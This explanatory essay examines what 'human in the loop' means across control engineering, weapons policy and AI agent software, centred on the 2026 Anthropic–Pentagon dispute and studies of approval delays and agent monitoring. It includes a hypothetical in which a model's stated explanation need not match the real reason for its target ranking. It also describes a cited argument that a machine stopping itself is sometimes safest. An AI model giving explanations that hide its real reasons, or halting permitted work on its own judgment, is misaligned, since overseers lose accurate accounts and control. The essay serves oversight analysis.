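American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, the model behind Anthropic's coding agent, since 2024. In late 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to argue about whether Claude could also direct weapons that choose their own targets, and by March 2026 they were in court.

A language model could be used in an attack in two ways. It could recommend targets by reading intelligence reports and giving an officer a list to approve, or it could be part of a weapon that selects targets after launch without anyone's approval. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a spectrum of military AI that starts with tools for analysing data and runs toward greater autonomy.

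The US military already uses AI, and Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports its official position that humans make the final decisions. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence that any leading AI model was being used in an autonomous weapon. The dispute was about whether to permit that use in the future.

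### What Anthropic refused

The fullest public record is Judge Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare". On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept.

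Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". (The Department of Defense now also uses the name Department of War.) Amodei uses "loop" in the same narrow sense as *Losing Humanity*.

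Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them. This objection, like the reason Pedelty gave in 1965, would no longer apply once the machine was good enough. Amodei also wrote that without proper oversight these weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops.

His position on a ship's gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches is less clear. The word "entirely" suggests that the sailor's presence would make the gun acceptable to him, although the Pentagon's directive classes it as autonomous.

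The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News. Despite this apparent agreement with Amodei, their standards give different results in the earlier example of a commander who sends autonomous aircraft after enemy bombers. Humans are out of the loop by Amodei's definition, because the aircraft select and attack the bombers themselves. The Pentagon would still find plenty of human involvement, because it counts the commander's decision to send the aircraft as human judgment, a reading that the Congressional Research Service shares.

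Both sides could therefore reject weapons that operate without humans and still disagree about these aircraft. Anthropic said the Pentagon's last contract language had made "virtually no progress" on keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

### The company as an unwanted human in the loop

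Hegseth's complaint was about the chain of command. At the February meeting, he said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. On 27 February, he accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". An Anthropic employee with that role would be a human in the loop in the strictest sense, since the military could not act without the employee's consent.

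Michael later traced this claim to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Such a requirement would be a serious defect if an officer had only minutes to respond to an attack. But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and the policy was only a promise in a contract. Anthropic could not see the military's requests to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

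The Pentagon's case is stronger without the phone call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A contract restriction does let a company limit what an accountable commander can do with a tool already in use, but the military can buy a different tool, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

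### Two courts and two time scales

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both on 9 March. On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the designation under the narrower law, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

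The judges in the two cases also emphasised different time scales. Lin relied on evidence that an installed model is static, so Anthropic has no part in what happens during an operation. The appeals court, responding to a similar argument, said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

Both points are right. Training, testing and retraining a model is a feedback loop that runs over months, and Anthropic's staff are in it. They are "on the loop" in Morris's sense, because they change how the model will behave next time. The Pentagon is also part of this loop because, according to the district court, it and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military approves it for use.

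Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in the second half of November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The second designation remains in force while the request is pending.

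### What OpenAI's contract secures

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line. The contract language it quotes is narrower, because it lets the military use the system for all lawful purposes and says the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

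The clause therefore protects only as much human control as another rule already requires. The table shows how the clause applies to four uses under the other rules described earlier.

| Use of the model | What the other rule requires | Does the clause forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directing approved autonomous aircraft that choose which bombers to attack | Appropriate human judgment, which a commander's order may satisfy | Probably not |
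| Choosing new targets for a semi-autonomous weapon | Operator control over the choice of targets | Probably |
| Deciding to fire on missiles in the boost phase | An affirmative human decision | Yes |
| Deciding to launch nuclear weapons | A human in the loop, under the 2022 posture review | Yes, while that policy lasts |

The last two fall under a second part of the clause, on high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval. Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting about the first case. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but not a human in the loop, so the clause has little to enforce there. Even where a rule requires human control, the word "independently" might allow a model to direct weapons while somebody watches.

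This fits the Pentagon's position that the military should be able to use the model for every lawful purpose and that no vendor should have a veto. The clause mostly restates limits the department already has, but it gives OpenAI a remedy, since the company says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

OpenAI is nonetheless confident that its models cannot power autonomous weapons. It gives several reasons besides the clause, including that the models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Running only in the cloud is an obstacle for a weapon that has to work without communications, but operators already control drones over satellite links, and a model in a data centre could send target coordinates the same way. Sari's networked weapons, in which one device finds the target and another attacks it, would not need a language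 model on the missile.

OpenAI also keeps control of its "safety stack" and can update its classifiers, which check whether anyone is crossing the company's red lines. If the classifiers can block a request, OpenAI has more power over a running operation than Anthropic had, because the monitoring on the version of Claude that Anthropic supplied to the military could not intervene.

OpenAI writes repeatedly that its own staff with security clearances will be "in the loop". The published terms do not let them approve or stop a strike, and Hegseth would presumably have refused terms that did. OpenAI mentions engineers who help the government and researchers who help improve the systems over time. Here "in the loop" partly has its office sense of knowing what is going on, and partly refers to the slow loop of training and testing.

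OpenAI's last reason is that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, disagree, citing the published language, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and the foundational treatise on American contract law. The contract's wording gives them some support, because it cites the January 2023 version of the directive for testing requirements but gives no date in the clause on human control.

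If they are right, the Pentagon could weaken the clause by changing its own policy. Under OpenAI's reading, the clause is fixed to a directive that already permits autonomous weapons.

### Maoz's argument and the best reply

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz thinks that arguments about whether a person is present miss the main danger, because nobody fully understands how AI systems work inside. He calls this problem an "intention gap" between the systems and the people who use them. His April essay in *MIT Technology Review* appeared in the magazine's Italian edition as *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (Maoz, 2026), with a headline that calls human intervention in an AI war an illusion.

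Suppose a model recommends bombing a warehouse and gives the strike a 90 percent chance of success. An officer looks at a recent picture, sees rockets being unloaded and approves. But the model ranked this warehouse above three others because its collapse would block the only road out of a town. The officer meant to destroy rockets and would have rejected a plan to trap civilians.

In Roff and Moyes's example, an operator who fires when a light comes on lacks information about the target. This officer has that information, enough time and the authority to refuse, but does not know why the model produced its output. A written explanation from the model might not give the actual reason, because the text need not match the calculation behind the output.

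The appeals judges raised a similar worry in May. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so distrust of Claude because of its opacity would also apply to whatever replaced it.

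*Measure what the machine does, not what it means* offers the best reply, which is that an army can test a system without knowing its intentions. For instance, the army could give the model 1,000 buildings that analysts have already identified, including 50 schools, and count how many of the schools the model recommends as targets. The Pentagon already evaluates Claude by its responses to realistic requests.

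The reply discusses a strike on a school that, according to a preliminary US military investigation, relied on outdated intelligence. Public satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building. The military used AI tools to process intelligence in that campaign, but this does not establish that a model picked the school. Either way, someone with a recent image could have caught the mistake without knowing how a model reasoned.

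The reply seems right for mistakes like this one, but it is weaker for the warehouse. If every rocket store in the test is beside an important road, a model that picks targets to destroy rockets will get the same score as one that picks them to block roads. The testers have to anticipate this difference and include cases that distinguish the two.

A commander can also use a good test score to decide whether to use the system at all, but not to identify which of today's 20 recommendations is wrong. Testing is part of the slow loop, in which the military chooses and improves its tools, while Maoz's officer is in the fast loop and has a single warehouse to approve or refuse.

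Other critics of the human in the loop point to speed rather than hidden reasoning. According to a 2026 essay in the US Army War College's War Room, people in very fast systems are likely to bundle decisions together, defer too much to the AI and change settings without permission to keep up. Even a perfect explanation from the model would not solve this, since nobody would have time to read it.

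On the other side, Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) rejects the claim that AI has removed humans from the loop in the Iran campaign, and finds that human judgment is still central to targeting. Maoz could agree that people approve the strikes but still question what they are approving.

| Speaker | The loop in question | What the human is supposed to do |
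|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A weapon's selection of and attack on a target | Take some part in it |
| Hegseth | The military chain of command | Decide without needing a supplier's consent |
| OpenAI, about its own staff | Running and improving the model | Stay informed, help and correct |
| Maoz | Approval of what an AI system proposes | Know what the system is trying to achieve |

### The Senate's text and the Pentagon's definitions

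On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons and urging the Pentagon to use them as much as possible.

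The draft also says more than the directive about what judgment requires. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end the operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

The first three would make it possible to have a human *on* the loop, though they would not guarantee that anyone supervised the system. The records might help investigators with a case like the warehouse, but only if they capture how the model actually ranked its targets.

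The committee would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, so a model could still recommend targets as long as a person decided whether to launch.

The full Senate and the House must also pass the bill before it becomes law, and it is unclear whether these provisions have survived since June. The Pentagon has moved faster on another of the committee's ideas, a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not legislate, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

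In July, Tan argued in *Just Security* that the Pentagon's definitions need an update but not an overhaul, at a time when there was no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The directive classes a weapon by who *selected* the target, and language models make that word harder to apply. Suppose a model lists 200 buildings overnight and an officer approves the whole list in ten minutes, or three seconds per building. The missiles that hit them are semi-autonomous, because formally a person selected every target. A new definition of "autonomous" would not change that unless it also specified what a person has to do to select a target.

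The White House's June order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the deadline passed by the end of September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The Arms Control Association's summer account described the January 2023 version as still in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2023 law requires the secretary to report any change to the defence committees within 30 days, so Congress should learn of any change even if the public does not. OpenAI would also have reason to ask, since a new directive could change what "Department policy" requires under its contract.

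## What the words kept, lost and gained

People have used "human in the loop" to describe both a pilot correcting a compass heading and an employee answering a message from a payment agent. The table compares eight uses of this phrase and related ones.

| Case | The loop | What the person contributes | While the person thinks | "Out of the loop" | Why a person is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
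| Control engineering, 1940s to 1960s | Error, correction, new measurement | The correction | The machine keeps moving | No person carries the signal | Machines cannot yet do the job |
| Undersea robots and operator research | The device's fast loop inside a slower loop of supervision | Goals, monitoring, occasional control | The device keeps working | The person has lost track | Unfamiliar jobs defeat the machine |
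| US Air Force plan, 2009 | Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting | A decision or an override | The enemy keeps acting | The machine decides alone | Trust in machines has to grow first |
| Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon, 2012 | Selecting and attacking a target (the Pentagon names no loop) | A command, a veto or prior judgment | The weapon waits or attacks, depending on its class | No human input, or too little to matter | To keep force lawful and somebody answerable |
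| UN talks, since 2013 | One attack, or a "wider loop" that includes the launch | Judgment, control and limits set in advance | The weapon acts within its limits | An override too weak to matter | To comply with the laws of war |
| European and Singaporean guidelines, 2019–2020 | One decision by the software, or its whole design and use | Approval, intervention or monitoring | The decision waits or takes effect | No option to override (Singapore only) | To prevent harm at a bearable cost |
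| Software agents | The program's cycle of actions | An answer to a request, or an interruption | The agent waits at a gate, and otherwise carries on | Nobody approves or watches | To catch mistakes and authorise risky steps |
| Pentagon disputes, 2026 | Target selection, the chain of command or model training | Consent, understanding or updates | Depends on the loop | No human part in selecting and attacking targets | Unreliable models, and command authority |

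Most of these loops still involve feedback, as a coding agent's does, but the person's role has changed more. The pilot made the corrections, while most people in the later cases give permission or can withdraw it.

The labels are least informative about the fourth column. An aircraft keeps turning while its pilot thinks, but an agent at an approval gate stops and waits.

### Sixty seconds to respond

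Suppose an agent must take 200 actions, one every 5 seconds. Left alone, it finishes in 16 minutes and 40 seconds. The person responsible for it needs 60 seconds to respond to any action.

If a person must approve each of an agent's 200 actions, nothing unapproved happens, but waiting 60 seconds for each approval adds 3 hours and 20 minutes to the run. Monitoring the agent instead adds no wait, but the agent takes 12 more actions after a mistake before the person stops it.

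A 60-second delay at a gate makes the process take longer, because the process stops and waits. Under monitoring, the process keeps running during the same delay, so the person loses control of it, as the pilot did.

If the agent sped up to one action every half second, the gates would still add 3 hours and 20 minutes, but the number of actions completed before a stop would rise to 120.

Many companies use something in between. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Requiring approval before every tenth action would add only 20 minutes to the example, and at most eight more unapproved actions could follow a mistake.

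Sixty seconds is also optimistic for somebody who was doing something else. In *Human Transient Into-the-Loop Simulation for NGATS*, a paper on plans for American air traffic control, Sheridan, Bürki-Cohen and Corker write that people need significant time to get "into the loop" when they have not been controlling. Most people tend to respond fairly quickly while a few take far longer, a pattern the paper shows in nuclear plant teams recovering from a simulated loss of coolant. If one response in the example took five minutes, 60 actions would go through before it came, so the typical response time is a poor basis for planning.

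How much those actions matter depends on whether anybody can undo them. It is easy to restore an edited file but hard to recall an email. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore defines interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop *and reverse* what an agent does. Whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

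### The gate stops only the agent

While the agent waits for approval, suppliers change prices, customers cancel orders and other agents keep working. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies approvals that are correct when given but wrong by the time the system acts. It measures an approval's age by dividing the delay by the time between the system's control steps and rounding up. With a delay of 60 seconds and a step every 5 seconds, the approval is 12 steps old. The figure is also 12 under monitoring, but here it counts steps taken by the agent's surroundings rather than by the agent.

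The experiments used five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to computers. A checker judged each proposed action, then judged the same action again under the conditions eight steps later. Between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of the approvals that were right at first were wrong by then.

The remedy they tested gives each approval an expiry time, calculated from how far the system is from its limit and how fast it has been moving recently. Suppose a network may lose up to 10 percent of its data packets, currently loses 6 percent, and typically moves by half a percentage point per step. It could reach the limit in eight steps, so the rule would reject an approval that is 12 steps old. In simulations, which involved no people, this cut the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8 percent. A sudden jump could defeat the rule, and the system also needs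 a safe fallback for when an approval expires.

Another remedy, which LangChain advises, is to check again before acting. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents on information that changes after they have read it. In an insurance task, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, and in 9 of 10 when the software showed it the current policy again. Opus 5 rechecked without help and succeeded every time. The samples were small, and Sonnet's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the study.

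An agent can be too slow for its surroundings even when no human has to approve its actions. In a colour-matching game described in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), an agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to click. A second program detected the change and discarded the click.

A gate can also pause only some of an agent's actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes tracing which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and letting the others continue. This saves time, but part of the process then keeps running while the person decides. If the software overlooks a dependency, the agent may build on a step that the person is about to refuse.

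### Delay and stability

The crossover model let engineers calculate the fastest disturbance a pilot could correct, one with a period of about four times the delay. "In the loop" no longer implies any such figure, although some specialists still make time part of the definition. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) count a human as in the loop only if actions come slowly enough for the person to know the state of the system and evaluate each recommendation. An operator with half a second to approve a shot would not be in the loop by that definition.

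Losing the idea of *stability* also matters, though less obviously. A person who keeps correcting an agent based on old information can make it swing back and forth. This doesn't happen in the 200-action example because the person stops the agent only once.

Sheridan, Bürki-Cohen and Corker simulated a controller that checks an aircraft with a one-second response lag, sets a correction and holds it until the next check. With a check every second, the aircraft slightly overshot its target. With a check every three seconds it oscillated, and with a check every five seconds the swings grew without limit. The pattern is the same at any timescale. If the aircraft and the checks are ten times slower and the corrections ten times gentler, the response has the same shape but takes ten times as long.

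The same thing could happen to a manager who checks a stock-ordering agent every Monday. If deliveries take three weeks, the shelves still look empty on the second Monday, so the manager raises the order again. Then everything arrives at once and the manager cuts the order too far. The term "on the loop" doesn't convey this risk, but a control engineer would ask how long deliveries take.

### Awareness and skill

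In the engineers' sense, a person in the loop had to be paying at least some attention, because the loop opened as soon as the pilot stopped looking at the compass. Under the definitions used for software agents, an employee who approves every request without reading it is still in the loop.

In *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a NASA series with a volume called "Man in the Loop", Smith (1967) wrote that a pilot who may have to take over must already be actively monitoring. Adapting to the controls might take 15 to 30 seconds, a delay that could be catastrophic in an emergency.

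This knowledge has survived, but mostly under other names. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists situation awareness, authority and skill as separate requirements for overseers to be able to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop".

It is less clear whether supervising software agents also erodes skill. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that applying Bainbridge's warning to these agents rests on analogy rather than measurement.

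### Which loop

Control engineers measured loops one at a time. Dukes and Sun, at Princeton University, devised a way to measure the performance of each loop independently in experiments with human operators.

A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 shows why the distinction matters. An automatic collision-avoidance system instructed the crew of a Boeing 757 to descend and the crew of a Tupolev 154 to climb. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and the pilot obeyed the controller. Sheridan and colleagues describe this as two control loops acting on one aircraft. People were involved both in the cockpits and on the ground, so knowing that there was a human in the loop does not help explain the collision.

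Some recent safety work is equally specific. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that scans chats for bomb threats and flags suspicious ones to an intelligence officer. The analysis treats the officer, whom many people would call the human in the loop, as part of the process under control. The officer does not receive the threats that the AI misses, so cannot correct those mistakes. Other people sample both flagged and unflagged chats and can update the AI.

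### Permission and responsibility

A pilot who steers accurately towards the wrong airport has a stable loop with a small error. Engineers' terms can describe the stability and the error, but not whether anybody was entitled to fly there. The later uses gained a way to describe whether an action was authorised. An employee who approves a payment makes it authorised, even if the agent would have sent exactly the same amount without approval.

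Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their definitions on this difference in the person's role. A human in the loop is a *gate*, without whom the process produces no decision. A human on the loop is a *switch*, who can change or stop a process that runs by default. The division falls between levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where it appears as just another step.

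The idea of human authority was already partly present in 1967, when Smith wrote that a person on board receives command authority "by convention" and therefore needs enough information to exercise judgment and a way to interrupt any automatic function. Many later definitions include the authority but do not mention the information.

Laws can also call for a person's involvement without requiring that person to exercise judgment. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many people read it as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux point out that a person who approves everything without judgment could satisfy that wording without providing meaningful oversight. They think the AI Act's requirement of *effective* oversight may protect people better, even where nobody has to approve each decision.

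Responsibility is a mixed gain for similar reasons. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. In the monitored version of the 200-action example, the person might have to answer for 12 actions that nobody could have stopped in time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* offers a useful test, under which the responsibility is fair only if the person can reject the work, ask for evidence, narrow the task or let it resume.

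### From stopgap to safeguard

Pedelty kept a person in the loop because machinery could not yet do the job. In weapons policy and agent software, the reason is often that the machine can already act alone. As machines improve, the first reason weakens, but the second may grow stronger because people give more capable machines more to do.

The reversal can't be dated precisely. While aircraft were becoming more automatic, Smith reported that missile systems were "being de-automated to allow man to participate". Smith also explained how pilots could end up doing work that automation would have done efficiently. A pilot who is on board for some other purpose is given command authority, has to monitor the controls to be ready to take over, and by then may as well operate them. In 2026, Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was still partly the same as Pedelty's.

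Anthropic's auto mode for its coding agent repeats Pedelty's three steps: people approved commands, Anthropic studied what their approvals achieved, and a second model now does most of the checking. This time, the task handed to the machine was a safeguard. Cheng and Cheng's suggestion to automate decisions that people repeatedly approve follows the same pattern.

A safeguard can be a machine rather than a person. Hobbs and Li describe Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It intervenes later than a pilot normally would, so that it does not interfere with the mission. By 2023 it had been in service for about nine years and had saved 13 pilots. In weapons policy terms, the machine is on the loop and supervises a human.

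*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues more generally that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then calls a person. If only speed and accuracy mattered, this would often be hard to dispute. The stronger reasons to involve a person are that someone must have the right to authorise the action and must answer for it.

### One agent, four labels

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. It reads the bank's replies and corrects failed payments by itself. An employee has to approve payments over 1,000 dollars and can stop the agent at any time, but for weeks has been approving requests without reading them.

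| Sense | What decides the label | The employee's position |
|---|---|---|
| Control engineering | Whether a person carries the feedback from the bank to the next payment | Not in the loop |
| Operator research | Whether the employee knows what the agent is doing | Out of the loop |
| Weapons policy | Whether an action needs a command, or a person can stop it | In the loop for large payments, on the loop for small ones |
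| Agent software | Whether the agent pauses for an answer | In the loop |

Now the company removes the gate, and the employee starts watching the payments closely and stops bad ones in time. Nothing has changed in the control engineering sense, but the employee is now on the loop for every payment in the weapons sense.

The other two labels swap. The employee now knows what is going on and so is no longer out of the loop in Endsley and Kiris's sense, but the software no longer has a "human in the loop" feature. A regulator who heard only that the human was now "out of the loop" could not tell whether oversight had improved.

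Baum and Laux's definitions resolve part of this conflict by tying the label to a particular process. In their example of a self-driving car, one person confirms lane changes, can override the route, and can adjust the emergency brakes in advance but not during an emergency. That person is a gate for the lane changes and a switch for the route. The definitions cannot be used to identify an employee who approves requests without reading them, and Baum and Laux say that a person's causal position alone does not make oversight effective.

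### Control theory applied to AI agents

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, bring stability back into the discussion. They study AI agents that control physical systems and can change how they do so, for example by adjusting their own settings, switching strategies or revising their goals. A stable system recovers from disturbances at a certain rate. Each of these freedoms uses up part of that margin, and so does delay. For delay and switching alone, the system is sure to settle if

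average time between switches > ln(ν) / (γ − β·τ)

Here γ is the recovery rate without delay, τ is the longest total delay, β is the amount the recovery rate falls per second of delay, and ν is the most one switch can increase the error measure. In a simulation without delay, the formula required at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. By the same formula, a delay that halved the recovery rate would double the required time to 2.6 seconds.

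Eslami and Yu's formula implies that an agent that waits longer for information should change strategy less often, though they acknowledge that its assumptions may be hard to verify for a language model. Their model includes the crossover model's delay but not its human operator. It treats what people tell the agent as an outside input and doesn't represent their reaction time or skill.

For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The paper expands Sheridan's five supervisory functions into seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand, and update the instructions for future tasks.

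The developers separated monitoring from *waiting*, when the agent worked and they did something else, such as watching YouTube in one case. Waiting and monitoring developers can both stop the agent, and both might count as "on the loop", but only a monitoring developer would notice a mistake as it happened. Reviewing finished work was also a separate stage, whereas Sheridan had included it in monitoring. Park and colleagues describe much of the supervisor's work that the loop labels leave out, but they do not measure how quickly anyone responds.

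Sheridan's framework may not transfer completely to software agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the framework was meant for physical systems with a clear ground truth. SUPERMAN either removed the nut from the bolt or didn't, but an agent's market report can look finished and still be wrong.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) treats oversight as a channel with limited capacity. It uses an old principle of cybernetics to require that the variety of situations a person can handle, multiplied by the help that tools provide, at least match the variety of the agents' behaviour. Variety is hard to count, but the 200-action example allows a rough calculation. The agent takes 12 actions a minute and the person can judge one, so tools would have to handle the other 11 or help the person judge 12 times faster.

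Researchers can also directly measure how much human work an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, one needed people to review 29.6 percent of its work and the other 39.2 percent.

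## Whether to keep, repair or drop the terms

If the same employee can be in the loop by one definition and out of it by another, one remedy is to stop using the phrases. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should drop them. Some legal scholars would rather regulate the whole arrangement of people and machines. Some computer scientists would keep "in the loop" but apply it to the AI.

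### The case for dropping them

DiNapoli objects first that the loop has no agreed boundaries, so the same person can be described as in it or on it. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver steers and switches the system on, and so is in the loop if the loop is driving the car. If the loop is only the control of speed and distance, the driver is monitoring a machine and is on the loop.

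The label for the AIM-120 missile (AMRAAM) shifts in the same way. An article in the magazine Providence points out that it depends on whether the loop includes the pilot's decision to fire. Even well-informed people draw the line in very different places. DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, who considers a person out of the loop if they only give the initial order. James Baker, a former judge, thinks a person is always in the loop, because somebody wrote the code and chose to use the machine.

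The phrase is still useful when the speaker names the loop. "The driver is in the steering loop and on the speed loop" is clear and true, but speakers usually don't say which loop they mean. Joseph Chapa, a Defense Department official, complained about the resulting confusion in a 2024 essay, *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"*. According to DiNapoli, Chapa applied a famous briefing by General Norman Schwarzkopf to an imaginary swarm of autonomous drones, and argued that the swarm could count as in, on or out of the loop.

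DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no standard for what the person does, so it covers even someone who isn't paying attention. This objection applies to the definitions now common in weapons policy and software, but not to the engineers' original one.

DiNapoli also complains that the phrase draws attention away from decisions made during design and testing. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the ship was using, one station could take over the steering from another unilaterally, and this had happened by accident. DiNapoli cites a report that nobody responsible for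 developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences.

The engineers' sense of "in the loop" describes the accident rather well, because the sailor at the helm was no longer in the steering loop and the crew did not understand why the ship was not responding. An investigator who looks only for a human in the loop, however, finds the sailors and may stop there.

Defining the loop by the firing of a weapon also leaves out software that helps choose targets. DiNapoli describes three such tools that the American military tested in 2020. One compiles data from many sources, another recognises threats and produces their coordinates, and the third matches targets with weapons. Directive 3000.09 doesn't govern these tools because they aren't weapons.

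Finally, DiNapoli and the Providence article object that the phrase puts the machine's task first and the person's place second. They would start from the human task. A shop that handles refunds might first ask what its staff need to treat customers fairly. The answer might be software that collects receipts and photographs rather than an agent that sends money. The order of the questions can clearly matter, but the phrase may not determine it. A company that mainly wants to cut staff will probably start from the machine whatever it calls the result.

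### Is "meaningful human control" any clearer?

DiNapoli would replace the loop terms with "meaningful human control", the standard that campaigners brought to the UN weapons talks. But the organisations that have tried to define it disagree. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, asked for a way to quickly suspend or abort an attack. Another group, Article 36, asks for the potential to intervene in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for supervision and the ability to intervene.

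A 2015 definition from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, has no such requirement. Horowitz, who later headed the office that revised the Pentagon's directive, co-wrote it. The definition requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators. A missile that nobody can call back therefore fails the other three definitions but can pass this one. Whether the missile qualifies depends on what the speaker means by the term, as it does with "the loop".

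By DiNapoli's own definition, control is generally meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape" what the system does. People can exercise this control when they design and test a system, operate it or supervise it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. He compares testing to bringing up a child. A father who has taught his own child to stop at the road can let her walk ahead, but he may have to take a neighbour's child by the hand.

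The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many hours of testing make up for an operator who cannot stop the weapon. DiNapoli thinks that C-RAM, the gun that shoots down rockets, can be under meaningful human control even in fully automatic mode, because engineers decided in advance what counts as a threat. He thinks the supervisor of a drone swarm can also have control by seeing the results and correcting the swarm afterwards. He compares this to making popcorn, where a person cannot control each kernel but can stop the microwave. By that standard, the swarm's first strike could be a mistake and the supervisor would still have meaningful control.

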